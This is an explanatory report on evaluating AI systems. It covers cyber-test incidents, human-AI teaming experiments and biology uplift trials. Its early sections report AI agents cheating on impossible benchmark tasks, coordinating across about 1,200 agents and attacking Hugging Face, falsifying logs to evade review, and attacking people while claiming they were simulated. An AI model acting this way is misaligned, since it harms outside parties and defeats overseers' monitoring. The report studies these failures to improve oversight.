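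AISI concluded that the agents acted as they did to complete the task. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe that no solution existed within the rules, and nearly impossible tasks may push models towards more extreme methods. But an agent sometimes behaved the same way when it had all the information it needed. The law firm Pinsent Masons, citing AISI's technical report, notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do on the internet. AISI had not previously thought such instructions necessary for models trained to behave well.

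AISI underestimated the danger of the test itself. It had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved. It paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October AISI had restricted internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run and reassessed how it designs them, and that it could resume most of its work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

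These changes make the tests safer but may make them less realistic, because criminals have internet access. AISI hopes to preserve realism with finer controls. Some loss of realism seems worth accepting because the alternative puts strangers at risk without their consent.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests built by one of Anthropic's partners. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 logs. It later found the fourth in relevant logs that this search had missed, and it found nothing else as serious in a wider search of 481 million logs.

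The models' behaviour was more excusable here than in AISI's test because the testers had given them false information, but Anthropic did not fully excuse it. According to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, Anthropic's September assessment contradicts its July explanation and treats the models' reasoning about their situation as biased.

### The attack on Hugging Face

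Also in July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' actions in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must use a specified software flaw to obtain a flag. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other.

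The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the specified flaw did not allow a break-in. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and one of them set up a message board that others discovered. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they believed the scoring system would also read their logs and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they started larger projects to make their cheating look legitimate. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of one of these projects. About 700 agents took part. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented the log check, so the flags the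 agents already had would have been enough.

Many agents joined in although they recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. At least one considered the attack malicious and refused. One agent acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to gather information for the others.

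The group reached milestones that its members could not have reached alone. Testing the same models one at a time would therefore have underestimated the risk, even if the tester had read each log carefully.

The logs were not fully reliable. Agents did extensive research on how to alter them, and about 7% of the logs that the investigators evaluated contained some false entries, though all the alterations were small. Even small alterations matter because CAISI and AISI both rely on log reviews to catch cheating, and a review works only if the log is accurate. Testers can guard against this by recording an agent's actions on a system the agent cannot reach.

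The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 logs. The logs were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some drafting decisions.

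Their remit did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure or the company's planned remedies. The report is therefore much better evidence of what the agents did than of why the models were disposed to do it. The Decoder reports that METR wants later inquiries to look for root causes, such as training runs that rewarded this behaviour, and to judge whether the developer's remedies would address them. Such inquiries could take weeks or months.

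For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has since introduced stricter isolation, monitoring of sessions in which the model uses tools and further controls to detect unauthorised behaviour, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI now plans for the possibility that criminals might misuse such a model to cause severe cyber harm, or that the model might cause it through its own unauthorised action. Its safeguards apply during development as well as after release, which makes sense because both July incidents happened in tests.

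### Building a test from a real failure

After its own incident, AISI recreated the evaluation in simulation so that researchers could repeat it without involving real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) observed Mythos 5 in this simulation and asked it about the scope of its task. As in the original incident, the model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so.

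In the recreated evaluation they were simulated, so the model's conclusion was right even though its reasons were bad. But Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so a sincere belief that nobody was real can't explain those attacks. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

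Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat an attack in a simulation as important evidence of a failure, even if the model had written that everything was fake. Their advice is sound for this kind of case, because the model wrote much the same thing when the people were real. When a model has written that its situation is fake, bad behaviour can therefore be stronger evidence than good behaviour.

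AISI then used the same type of scenario to test a new model before its release, and describes the method in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). A tool called Petri uses language models to simulate the whole environment, including the responses the agent receives when it runs a command or contacts somebody. The agent gets a cyber task, as in the real incidents, and the testers check whether it attacks anyone outside the task's scope. AISI again switched off the developer's filters to see what the model would attempt.

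GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations (Constantin, 2026). It created fake identities and tried to get malicious code into simulated open-source projects. AISI found that Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, but OpenAI found that it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall.

Both findings can be true. OpenAI's is an overall result from its alignment evaluations, while AISI tested one kind of situation, which it chose because models had already failed in it. A company that wants an agent for office work might reasonably give more weight to the overall result, but AISI's finding is more relevant to anybody who plans to run the model on difficult cyber tasks with an internet connection.

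Incident-based simulations also offer an unusual chance to compare a test with a real failure. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten problem runs in July, and that AISI and Anthropic both later found it the most aggressive model they tested. This agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the simulations can predict failures, because the researchers already knew what had happened when they built them. A better check would be to record how often a new model attempts such behaviour in simulation, then count its attempts in later, closely monitored evaluations.

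Newer models behaved better in these investigations. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of improved training or greater awareness of being evaluated. Only improved training would be a reason to expect better behaviour in real use.

A test built from a known incident also loses value as developers learn about it, because they can train a model on similar scenarios and it may then behave well in those but still fail in others. OpenAI's revised system card for GPT-6 Astra addresses this by identifying which evaluations the company built after training. It also explains how a honeypot test, which tempts the model with an opportunity to misbehave, relates to the model's training and to the Hugging Face incident. Other testers could keep some versions of a scenario private and change its details, for example by replacing the open-source project with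 a supplier's billing system. If a model behaved well only in the version that resembled the published incident, they would know it had learned little beyond avoiding that incident.

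## Operators and AI systems in mock workplaces

The agents in the July incidents acted without anyone approving their steps. Many other AI systems only give advice, and a staff member decides whether to follow it. The risk then depends on the staff as well as the software, because a bad recommendation does no harm if somebody catches it. In a mock workplace, a system's intended users work with it in a staged version of their job, and testers record what the users do with its advice.

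### Over-reliance and under-use

Over-reliance means following a system's advice when it is wrong. Under-use means rejecting the advice when it is right, or not consulting the system at all. Testers can measure both if they know the correct answer to every case:

over-reliance rate = wrong recommendations accepted / all wrong recommendations

under-use rate = correct recommendations rejected / all correct recommendations

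Suppose that a bank's document-checking software gives the right verdict on 90 cards out of 100, and a clerk can overrule it. The clerk accepts 60% of the wrong verdicts and rejects 10% of the right ones. This corrects 4 of the software's 10 mistakes but adds 9 new ones, so together they get 85 cards right, fewer than the software alone. If the clerk rejected only 2% of the right verdicts, they would get about 92 right. Correct advice is usually much more common than wrong advice, so rejecting even a small share of it can outweigh the mistakes the clerk corrects. The bank might still prefer to keep the distrustful clerk if the 4 corrected mistakes were forgeries and the 9 new ones only delayed honest customers.

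A clerk who accepts a wrong verdict from the software might have made the same mistake alone, so accepting it does not prove that the clerk relied on the software. Testers can check by having other clerks judge the same cards without the software. They can also ask each clerk for a verdict before showing the software's, but this changes the job, because few clerks would do that at a real desk.

Time and workload help explain the error rates. Computer logs record how long tasks take, and researchers usually measure workload with a questionnaire about mental effort and time pressure. Neither measure is easy to interpret alone, because a clerk who accepts every AI verdict without checking it will work quickly and report a low workload.

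Operators can also under-use an AI system for reasons other than distrust. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that getting US Air Force leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. An operator without permission to act on a recommendation will reject it however good it is, and a log of clicks won't record the reason.

### MITRE's lab and its assurance process

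MITRE's AI Assurance and Discovery Lab, which opened in March 2024, grew out of frequent requests for one-off assessments of AI. Stars and Stripes (2024) reports that the lab has room for 50 people in person and 4,000 remotely. The lab accepts systems at any stage, from an idea to a product in use, according to MITRE's *AI Assurance & Discovery Lab*.

The lab follows a four-step process that MITRE set out in June 2024. Investigators first work out what could go wrong, given the system's purpose, its surroundings and the ways people might misuse it. They then rank the risks by estimated likelihood and severity. Next, they test the important ones, ideally on single components, on the whole system, with users and in operational settings. Finally, they reduce the risks by changing the system or the way people use it, and measure the risk that remains.

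The results go into an assurance plan, which the system's owner is supposed to update for as long as the system is in use. The plan names the people responsible for monitoring and specifies which changes should trigger a new assessment. Investigators can stop after any step, and MITRE found that the report from the first step was useful on its own, so the process is practical for a small project. A buyer who is told that a product has been through the process should therefore ask which steps were completed.

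For tests with people, the lab has two rooms with recording equipment, where staff can recreate a job and observe people doing it with an AI system. In a slide presentation, MITRE (2024) explains that the rooms can be synchronised with its Human-Centered AI Test Harness, a web-based program that also works elsewhere. The harness translates events on a participant's screen into behaviours researchers want to study, and presents questionnaires automatically. In a test of the document checker, for example, enlarging the photograph before clicking "accept" could count as checking the verdict, while clicking within a second could count as not checking it.

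The harness can run experiments in which the same people work with and without the AI system, or in which different people do each. Using the same people removes differences in skill from the comparison, but they may do better the second time because of practice.

### From a tabletop exercise to a field exercise

Design faults such as a misplaced button can be found without the expense of a full simulation. *SEAL and SIMEX* (Page, 2023) describes six kinds of experiment in order of increasing realism, with scale, time and cost rising too. MITRE developed this sequence for its military simulation programme, which is older than the AI lab, but it would also suit the bank.

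| Step on the ladder | What it might look like for the document checker |
|---|---|
| Concept exploration event | Clerks and developers discuss where the software would fit into the job |
| Lightweight tabletop experiment | Clerks talk through a few printed cases with invented verdicts |
| Heavyweight tabletop experiment | Clerks, managers and fraud investigators play out a week of cases |
| Lightweight simulation | A few clerks use the software on stored photographs |
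| Heavyweight simulation | Clerks staff a full review desk with queues, telephone calls and testers posing as a fraud ring |
| Field exercise | Clerks use the software in a branch, with actors as customers |

A tabletop exercise can reveal that the software has no way to flag a damaged card, but it is poor at measuring over-reliance because participants have time to think and colleagues to ask. Over-reliance probably depends on how busy the clerk is, so testers need at least a simulation with a realistic workload to measure it.

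MITRE's simulation-based experiments involve from a few to dozens of operators and typically take about five and a half months from first concept to analysis. The programme ran more than 80 of them between 2002 and 2023, on subjects including drone swarms, border security and tax fraud.

Page also separates experiments by purpose. A discovery experiment introduces something new and records how people use it. A hypothesis test is designed to disprove a specific prediction, and a demonstration recreates something already known. The purpose affects how reliable a figure is. For example, if researchers keep adjusting the software during a discovery experiment, the error rate at the end is for a version that nobody has tested under fixed conditions.

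### The microscope, the identity checks and the robot

MITRE piloted its process on five systems, in what it calls lightweight, rapid investigations, and has published some findings for three of them. The other two were a tool for searching policies and one that recommends courses of action.

The first case was a microscope that a company had built to make diagnoses faster and more accurate, using AI to highlight possible cancer cells in the pathologist's view. MITRE wrote software that degraded the images with flaws that occur in ordinary laboratories, including poor focus, uneven lighting, coloured fringes from the lens and dark edges that hide cells. These flaws made it harder to identify potentially cancerous cells, and MITRE suggested that the company refine the product before anyone used it in a clinic.

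The advice seems sensible, but MITRE's account has no figures for how many cells the software missed or how blurred the images had to be. A pathologist who sees a badly blurred slide will refocus the microscope, so the most dangerous images may be those that look fine to a person but cause the software to make errors. To find them, MITRE would have to show pathologists the same degraded images and record which of the software's errors they accepted.

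The second case covered systems that check identity documents and faces, for example at airports. MITRE found that they did not always capture usable pictures, that face verification worked better for some demographic groups than others, and that the reasons for a decision were unclear. It also warned that people might expect the system to be more or less reliable than it is, which could lead to "low utilization or over-reliance". Falsified data could fool the document checks, so for settings where security matters most, MITRE proposed looking documents up in an online database. Again, MITRE reported no error rates by group and no count of staff who relied on the system too much or too little.

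MITRE's most detailed example is a hospital robot that it built by installing its own software on a commercial robot. The robot finds a patient's room, checks the patient's identity, measures vital signs with a camera and enters them in the medical record. The two main hazards found on the first pass through the process were that the robot might record one patient's vital signs under another's name, which could lead to the wrong treatment, and that it might get lost and delay care.

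MITRE added several identity checks, such as the patient's wristband, name and date of birth, and a separate positioning system that works like an indoor GPS. It then repeated the process and listed 58 risks for the completed robot. After tests on computers, in simulation, on the robot and with human participants, it concluded that the risks were adequately controlled.

The identity checks are designed so that a patient is harmed only if several unlikely, independent failures coincide. Suppose that each of three checks misses a wrong patient 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three checks will miss one wrong patient in a million. But a confused patient who answers to the wrong name may also agree to the wrong date of birth. If those two checks always failed together, the figure would be one in 10,000. MITRE has not published the number of participants, the failure rates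 or whether any participants were confused or ill, so readers cannot tell which figure is closer.

The robot was a prototype, and MITRE designed monitoring and change-control measures for it but did not put them into practice, so there is no record of whether the 58 risks were the right ones. MITRE does not report whether the makers of the microscope and the identity systems followed its advice, or what happened afterwards. The cases are good evidence that the process finds plausible problems, but little evidence that it finds the ones that matter most in use.

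MITRE does not seem to have published a comparable case since. The US National Institutes of Health worked with MITRE on pilot projects in biomedical research. NIH (2026) reports that researchers lacked standard guidance, benchmarks and testing methods, and often had to build their own tools. NIH and MITRE recommend a shared assurance lab to fill these gaps. NIH's summary has no results on how well people worked with any particular system.

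### Volunteers at the Maryland Test Facility

The DHS tests in Maryland, by contrast, include error rates. Their participants play customers rather than clerks. In one part of the Remote Identity Validation Rally, software had to decide whether a selfie from an ordinary smartphone matched the photograph on an identity document. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that DHS tested 16 vendors' systems with 1,632 volunteers. Ten systems met all the minimum thresholds and five met the stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Some systems failed before comparing any faces because they could not crop the photograph from the document properly.

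Another part of the rally covered liveness detection, which is supposed to reject masks and printed photographs. DHS tested 12 passive systems, which judge a picture after it is taken, and 6 active ones, which take part in the capture. It ran the passive systems on images it already had. The active systems needed live users, according to a vendor's announcement, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026). Live sessions also let DHS measure how long the check took and how satisfied people were. However, DHS would have to bring in volunteers again to test next year's active systems, while it can run new passive ones on the same stored images.

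Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* confirms that Identy.io's system accepted none of the attacks, the best result of the 18 systems. It also had the highest user satisfaction of the active systems, so security and ease of use do not always conflict. But results varied widely across the field. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* describes liveness detection as better than document checking but far worse than face matching.

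Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports that, in an earlier Maryland test, the more effective face-matching systems performed consistently across demographic groups and types of phone. This is consistent with MITRE's finding about demographic groups. Fatima and colleagues found unequal treatment by race in one of five products, and inequality may be concentrated in the weaker ones. A buyer therefore needs results for the particular product, which MITRE's summary does not provide.

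DHS knows the correct answers, so its error rates are more trustworthy than a panel's opinion would be. The tests leave out the staff member who sees the software's verdict and decides what to do. DHS could add that person cheaply by showing its stored images, with the software's verdicts, to professional identity-check reviewers.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

The US Air Force has tested AI tools with battle managers, the professionals who would use them to direct aircraft and weapons during combat. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), software teams spend about two weeks building the tools, and battle managers work through a simulated battle first without the tools and then with them. Deb Henley, who works in Air Force public affairs, has written the official accounts, beginning with *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle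 management decisions* (Henley, 2025).

| | DASH 1 (April 2025) | DASH 2 (July 2025) | DASH 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Choose the best available weapon for a target | Draw up plans that combine several forces |
| Software teams | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Operators | US and Canadian | US | US, Canadian and British |
| Speed with AI | Average decision time fell to a seventh | Recommendations in under 10 seconds | Plans in under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people |
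| Quality | Software errors on par with human errors | Software errors on par with human errors | 97% of the best tool's plans valid, against 48% of people's |

The DASH 1 battle managers always worked without the tools first. The second scenario was similar but not identical, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Practice is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain in speed, though it could easily hide or create a small difference in errors. Having half the crews start with the tools would have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the tools.

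Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person who spent ten seconds checking each solution would need almost 17 hours. The tools ranked their suggestions so operators could look only at the first few, which makes the quality of the ranking more important than the number of solutions. About 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid. If errors were independent and equally likely at every rank, its top five would include at least one invalid recommendation 83% of the time.

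Estimates of the speed gain in DASH 2 differ. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, put the gain at sixteenfold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. Major General Robert Claude said that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) divides each time by the number of plans and gets a factor of 400. None of these figures includes the time needed to find the bad plans, a step Claude considered essential. He said the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with the enthusiasm of the Air Force's press release.

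An error rate "on par" with people is also hard to interpret without knowing the human rate. In DASH 3, fewer than half of the human plans were valid. If people did as badly in DASH 2, software that matched them would not be safe to follow without checking.

### The 97% and 48% figures

The DASH 3 result is the most striking in the series. Henley attributes it to Ohlund in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. It compares the best of several tools with people in general, and Henley does not give the other tools' scores or the number of plans. Sampling error alone probably can't explain the gap. Even if people had produced only 25 plans, 12 of them valid, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 28% to 69%, far below the best tool's 97%.

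The test conditions better explain at least part of the result. Ohlund described them in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship, and put the operators under time pressure. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Real weapons performance data are classified, so everyone worked from unclassified approximations. The people and the software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but under pressure the people forgot or misremembered parts of it.

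The company behind the best tool had put all the data into a consistent format and translated the written guidance for its software. A fairer comparison would give the human planners the same cleaned data in a searchable table. If their share of valid plans then rose from 48% to 80%, most of the benefit would come from the cleaned data rather than from AI.

The simulation also could not fully include weather, so staff announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. Claude's example of a subtle error in DASH 2 involved weather, and the 97% figure may be too high for a battle in which the software has to work out the effects of weather itself.

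It is also unclear who decided which plans were valid. Breaking Defense reports only that "the Air Force evaluated" them, and Henley refers to an unnamed assessment team in DASH 1. The 711th Human Performance Wing, an Air Force research unit, collected data on performance and workload in DASH 2, but Henley gives no workload figures. The Air Force was therefore judging its own project, which is normal at an early stage. But whether a plan would work is a matter of expert opinion, unlike whether a face is a mask, so at the least, more than one judge should score each plan without knowing whether it came from software.

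The published quality figures also cover only the software's plans and the people's plans, not the plans people chose with the software's help, so they can't show how many bad recommendations the operators accepted. To calculate an over-reliance rate, the organisers would need to note each invalid recommendation and what the operator did with it, which may already be possible from the recordings.

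Ohlund does not consider any of the DASH 3 tools ready for use. Drawing up courses of action is also only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If all the steps took equally long, cutting this one from 19 minutes to one would shorten the whole process by about 7%. If software did all 13 steps and got each right 97% of the time, independently of the others, only about two thirds of the plans would be free of errors. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that the Air Force has since tested several tools together. Experiments of that kind could show whether people catch errors that pass from one tool to the next.

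Measurement improved in one respect in a 2026 experiment, where software scored each run as it happened. A crew led by a Space Force officer worked with and without the vendors' tools. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes the lead researcher as finding that a well-designed team of people and machines frees up operators' mental resources, but gives no figures for this or for decision quality.

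### What staging changes

People in a staged workplace know they are being watched, so they are likely to check recommendations more carefully than they would after six months in the job. This would make over-reliance look rarer than it is. Low stakes have the opposite effect. The DASH organisers could add time pressure in their Las Vegas office, but not the fear that a bad plan would get somebody killed. Similarly, a Maryland volunteer whose selfie fails loses little, while someone applying for benefits might try ten more times or give up.

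Fatigue is easier to reproduce, but doing so is expensive. The DASH 2 simulations lasted 45 minutes each, and operators in DASH 3 had an hour for their problems. An operator who checks every recommendation in the first hour may not do so in the tenth. Testers could run a few full shifts and compare the last hour with the first.

Gaps in operators' training can bias a result in either direction. Operators who don't know a system may reject good advice, and those who don't know the task may accept bad advice because they can't judge it. A battle manager in DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' weapons and sensors. He welcomed a tool that suggested options he would not have thought of, but he is also least able to check those options.

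The DASH developers often sat beside the operators and changed the software in response to their comments. This is a good way to build a tool, but people may judge software more generously if they helped design it, and in real use operators would not have a developer beside them. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began DASH 3 as a sceptic, said her trust grew when she saw that some outputs were about "80% solutions" and a good starting point. More trust is an improvement only if the tool deserves it, and with seven tools of presumably different quality, the Air Force could check whether operators trusted the better ones more.

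The rarity of real failures is probably the hardest condition to reproduce. Suppose document-checking software makes one mistake in 1,000 cards. A clerk who reviews 50 cards an hour would need about 400 hours to encounter 20 mistakes. Testers can plant mistakes in one card out of ten and finish in four hours, but the clerk soon learns to distrust the software. The test then measures over-reliance in a clerk who expects errors, while the real danger is over-reliance by a clerk who has not seen an error for weeks.

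One remedy is to vary the software's error rate between groups of clerks, using rates such as one in 5, one in 20 and one in 100, and see whether clerks accept a larger share of the mistakes when mistakes are rarer. If they do, the bank should expect clerks to accept a larger share in real use than in any of the test groups. Once the software is in use, the bank could also occasionally add a known forgery, with a false "genuine" verdict attached, to the clerks' ordinary queue. It would have to tell the clerks that this happens from time to time, but not when, and make sure that no account was opened as a result.

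## Randomised trials of whether AI helps people do harmful tasks

In the Air Force's DASH 1 experiment, every crew worked without the AI tools first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. A randomised trial avoids this problem by letting chance decide who gets AI. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar in skill and motivation, and a large difference in their results is probably due to the AI. Governments and AI companies use such trials to find out whether AI would help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. The comparison group usually has the internet, since a would-be attacker has that already:

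uplift = success rate with AI and the internet − success rate with the internet alone

These trials are called "uplift" studies, which implies that AI helps. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the name a misnomer in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* because some trials find no improvement.

Researchers choose the main outcome before the trial starts and register it publicly. If they compared the groups on 20 outcomes and picked the best afterwards, they would probably find a "significant" difference even if AI had no effect. The people who score the work should not know which participants had AI. But the participants do know, and those with AI may try harder or give up sooner because of what they expect from it.

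### Active Site's laboratory trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. It took place near Boston between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. An independent statistician assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The random numbers came from a public NIST service, so outsiders could check the draw.

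Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each over eight weeks. Their tasks were a safe stand-in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The AI group could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that screen conversations for dangerous biology.

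Couriers mixed the samples from both groups before passing them to the scientists who assessed them. After the sessions ended, the researchers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus to a fifth of the original. They did not yet know which samples came from which group, so they could not have used the change to favour either one.

The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). Active Site also reports results for each task.

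| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference for growing cells came closest, and the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on that task was significant (80% against 63%). That comparison is less reliable because it leaves out people who dropped out, and AI may have affected who stayed.

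The researchers also divided the four main laboratory tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these, more of the AI group than the control group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has usually completed the first four, so a small early lead can carry through to later steps. Using a statistical model that allowed for this, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

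The AI group could be ahead on nearly every step and still behind on the main outcome because only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead on that outcome too.

In a companion study, biology experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) had forecast that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The forecast for the internet group was too high, but within the margin of error. The forecast for the AI group was far too high. Only four of that group's 77 members succeeded, which would almost never happen if the true rate were 27%.

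Some of the reasons appear in the participants' records. The AI group placed its first orders sooner but was no more likely to order the right things, because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have examined pictures of their cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group came to think AI was helping them less, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped.

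The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies that might welcome a reassuring result. The Forum had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design. Blinded scoring and advance registration also make the result hard to bias.

### What 76 people per group can detect

A trial's statistical power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%, or four times in five. If the true success rates in the two groups are p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

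n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.84 corresponds to 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm. If p₁ is 6.6% and p₂ is 22%, n is 77, almost exactly the size of Active Site's groups. A trial of this size would therefore have an 80% chance of detecting a change only if AI more than tripled the completion rate, to roughly 22%.

Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement and is therefore slightly more sensitive to it. They calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, to a completion rate of about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%. They had planned for much easier tasks, with 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group succeeding. Even if the forecasters had been exactly right, the trial would have missed the effect between a quarter and a third of the time.

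Statistical power describes what a trial is likely to detect, but once the results are in, the confidence interval is a better guide to what they exclude. In the Active Site trial, the completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. In percentage points, the interval runs from about 10 points worse to 7 points better. This excludes the 15-point gain that the forecasters expected. They also expected AI to multiply the completion rate by 2.25, which the result does not exclude, because that increase would add only about eight points to a base rate of 6.6%, and the base rate is itself uncertain.

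The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn a large share of novices into competent virus-builders within eight weeks, but poor evidence that they made no difference. Doubling a small chance of success would double the expected number of successful attackers, which would matter for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

A trial of a given size can detect a smaller relative change when the outcome is more common. If half of the internet group completed some step, 76 people per group would be enough to detect a rise to about 72%, which is 1.4 times the original rate, compared with 3.3 times for the rarer outcome. This is one reason to measure intermediate steps, although completing only some of the steps towards making a virus is not dangerous in itself.

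Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a single model and estimated that people with AI were between 0.69 and 2.4 times as likely to complete the core tasks as those without it. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The model also assumes that AI's effect on one task gives some information about its effect on the others, which is plausible but hard to check with five tasks.

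### Much larger effects on written tasks

Researchers from Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing AI, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found a far larger effect when novices answered biology questions on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it.

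That figure is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy. Adjusted accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%. This is still a big improvement, and it was statistically significant. Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a task for which the researchers had given participants the most important scientific paper, so perhaps AI had been most useful for finding such papers.

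The design was weaker than Active Site's. The researchers randomly assigned 47 participants with science or engineering backgrounds to work with or without AI, usually on one long task each. The other ten participants answered the shorter questions, which made up six of the eight sets, and alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order. Ten people are a small sample for drawing conclusions about novices in general. They could also have learned things while using AI that helped them on the next question, when they worked without it, which would make AI's effect look smaller.

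The best AI model working alone did better than novices using AI on most of the sets where the researchers could compare them, so the novices were discarding or spoiling some good answers. They were also overconfident, scoring about 45% on average when they said they were completely sure. Overconfidence is a bigger problem in a laboratory than on a test, because a novice who is sure of a wrong answer may lose a week's work.

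AISI has also reported results where AI helped more. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that people without a scientific background who used AI to write instructions for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible set, compared with people using only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the AI group would have.

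In other internal studies, AISI found that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. AISI's summary gives no success rate for novices without AI, so it does not show how much AI helped. The link with heavier use may also exist because determined people both use AI more and succeed more often. Active Site looked for the same link in its cell-growing task and found no clear evidence of it.

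### Watching ten people closely

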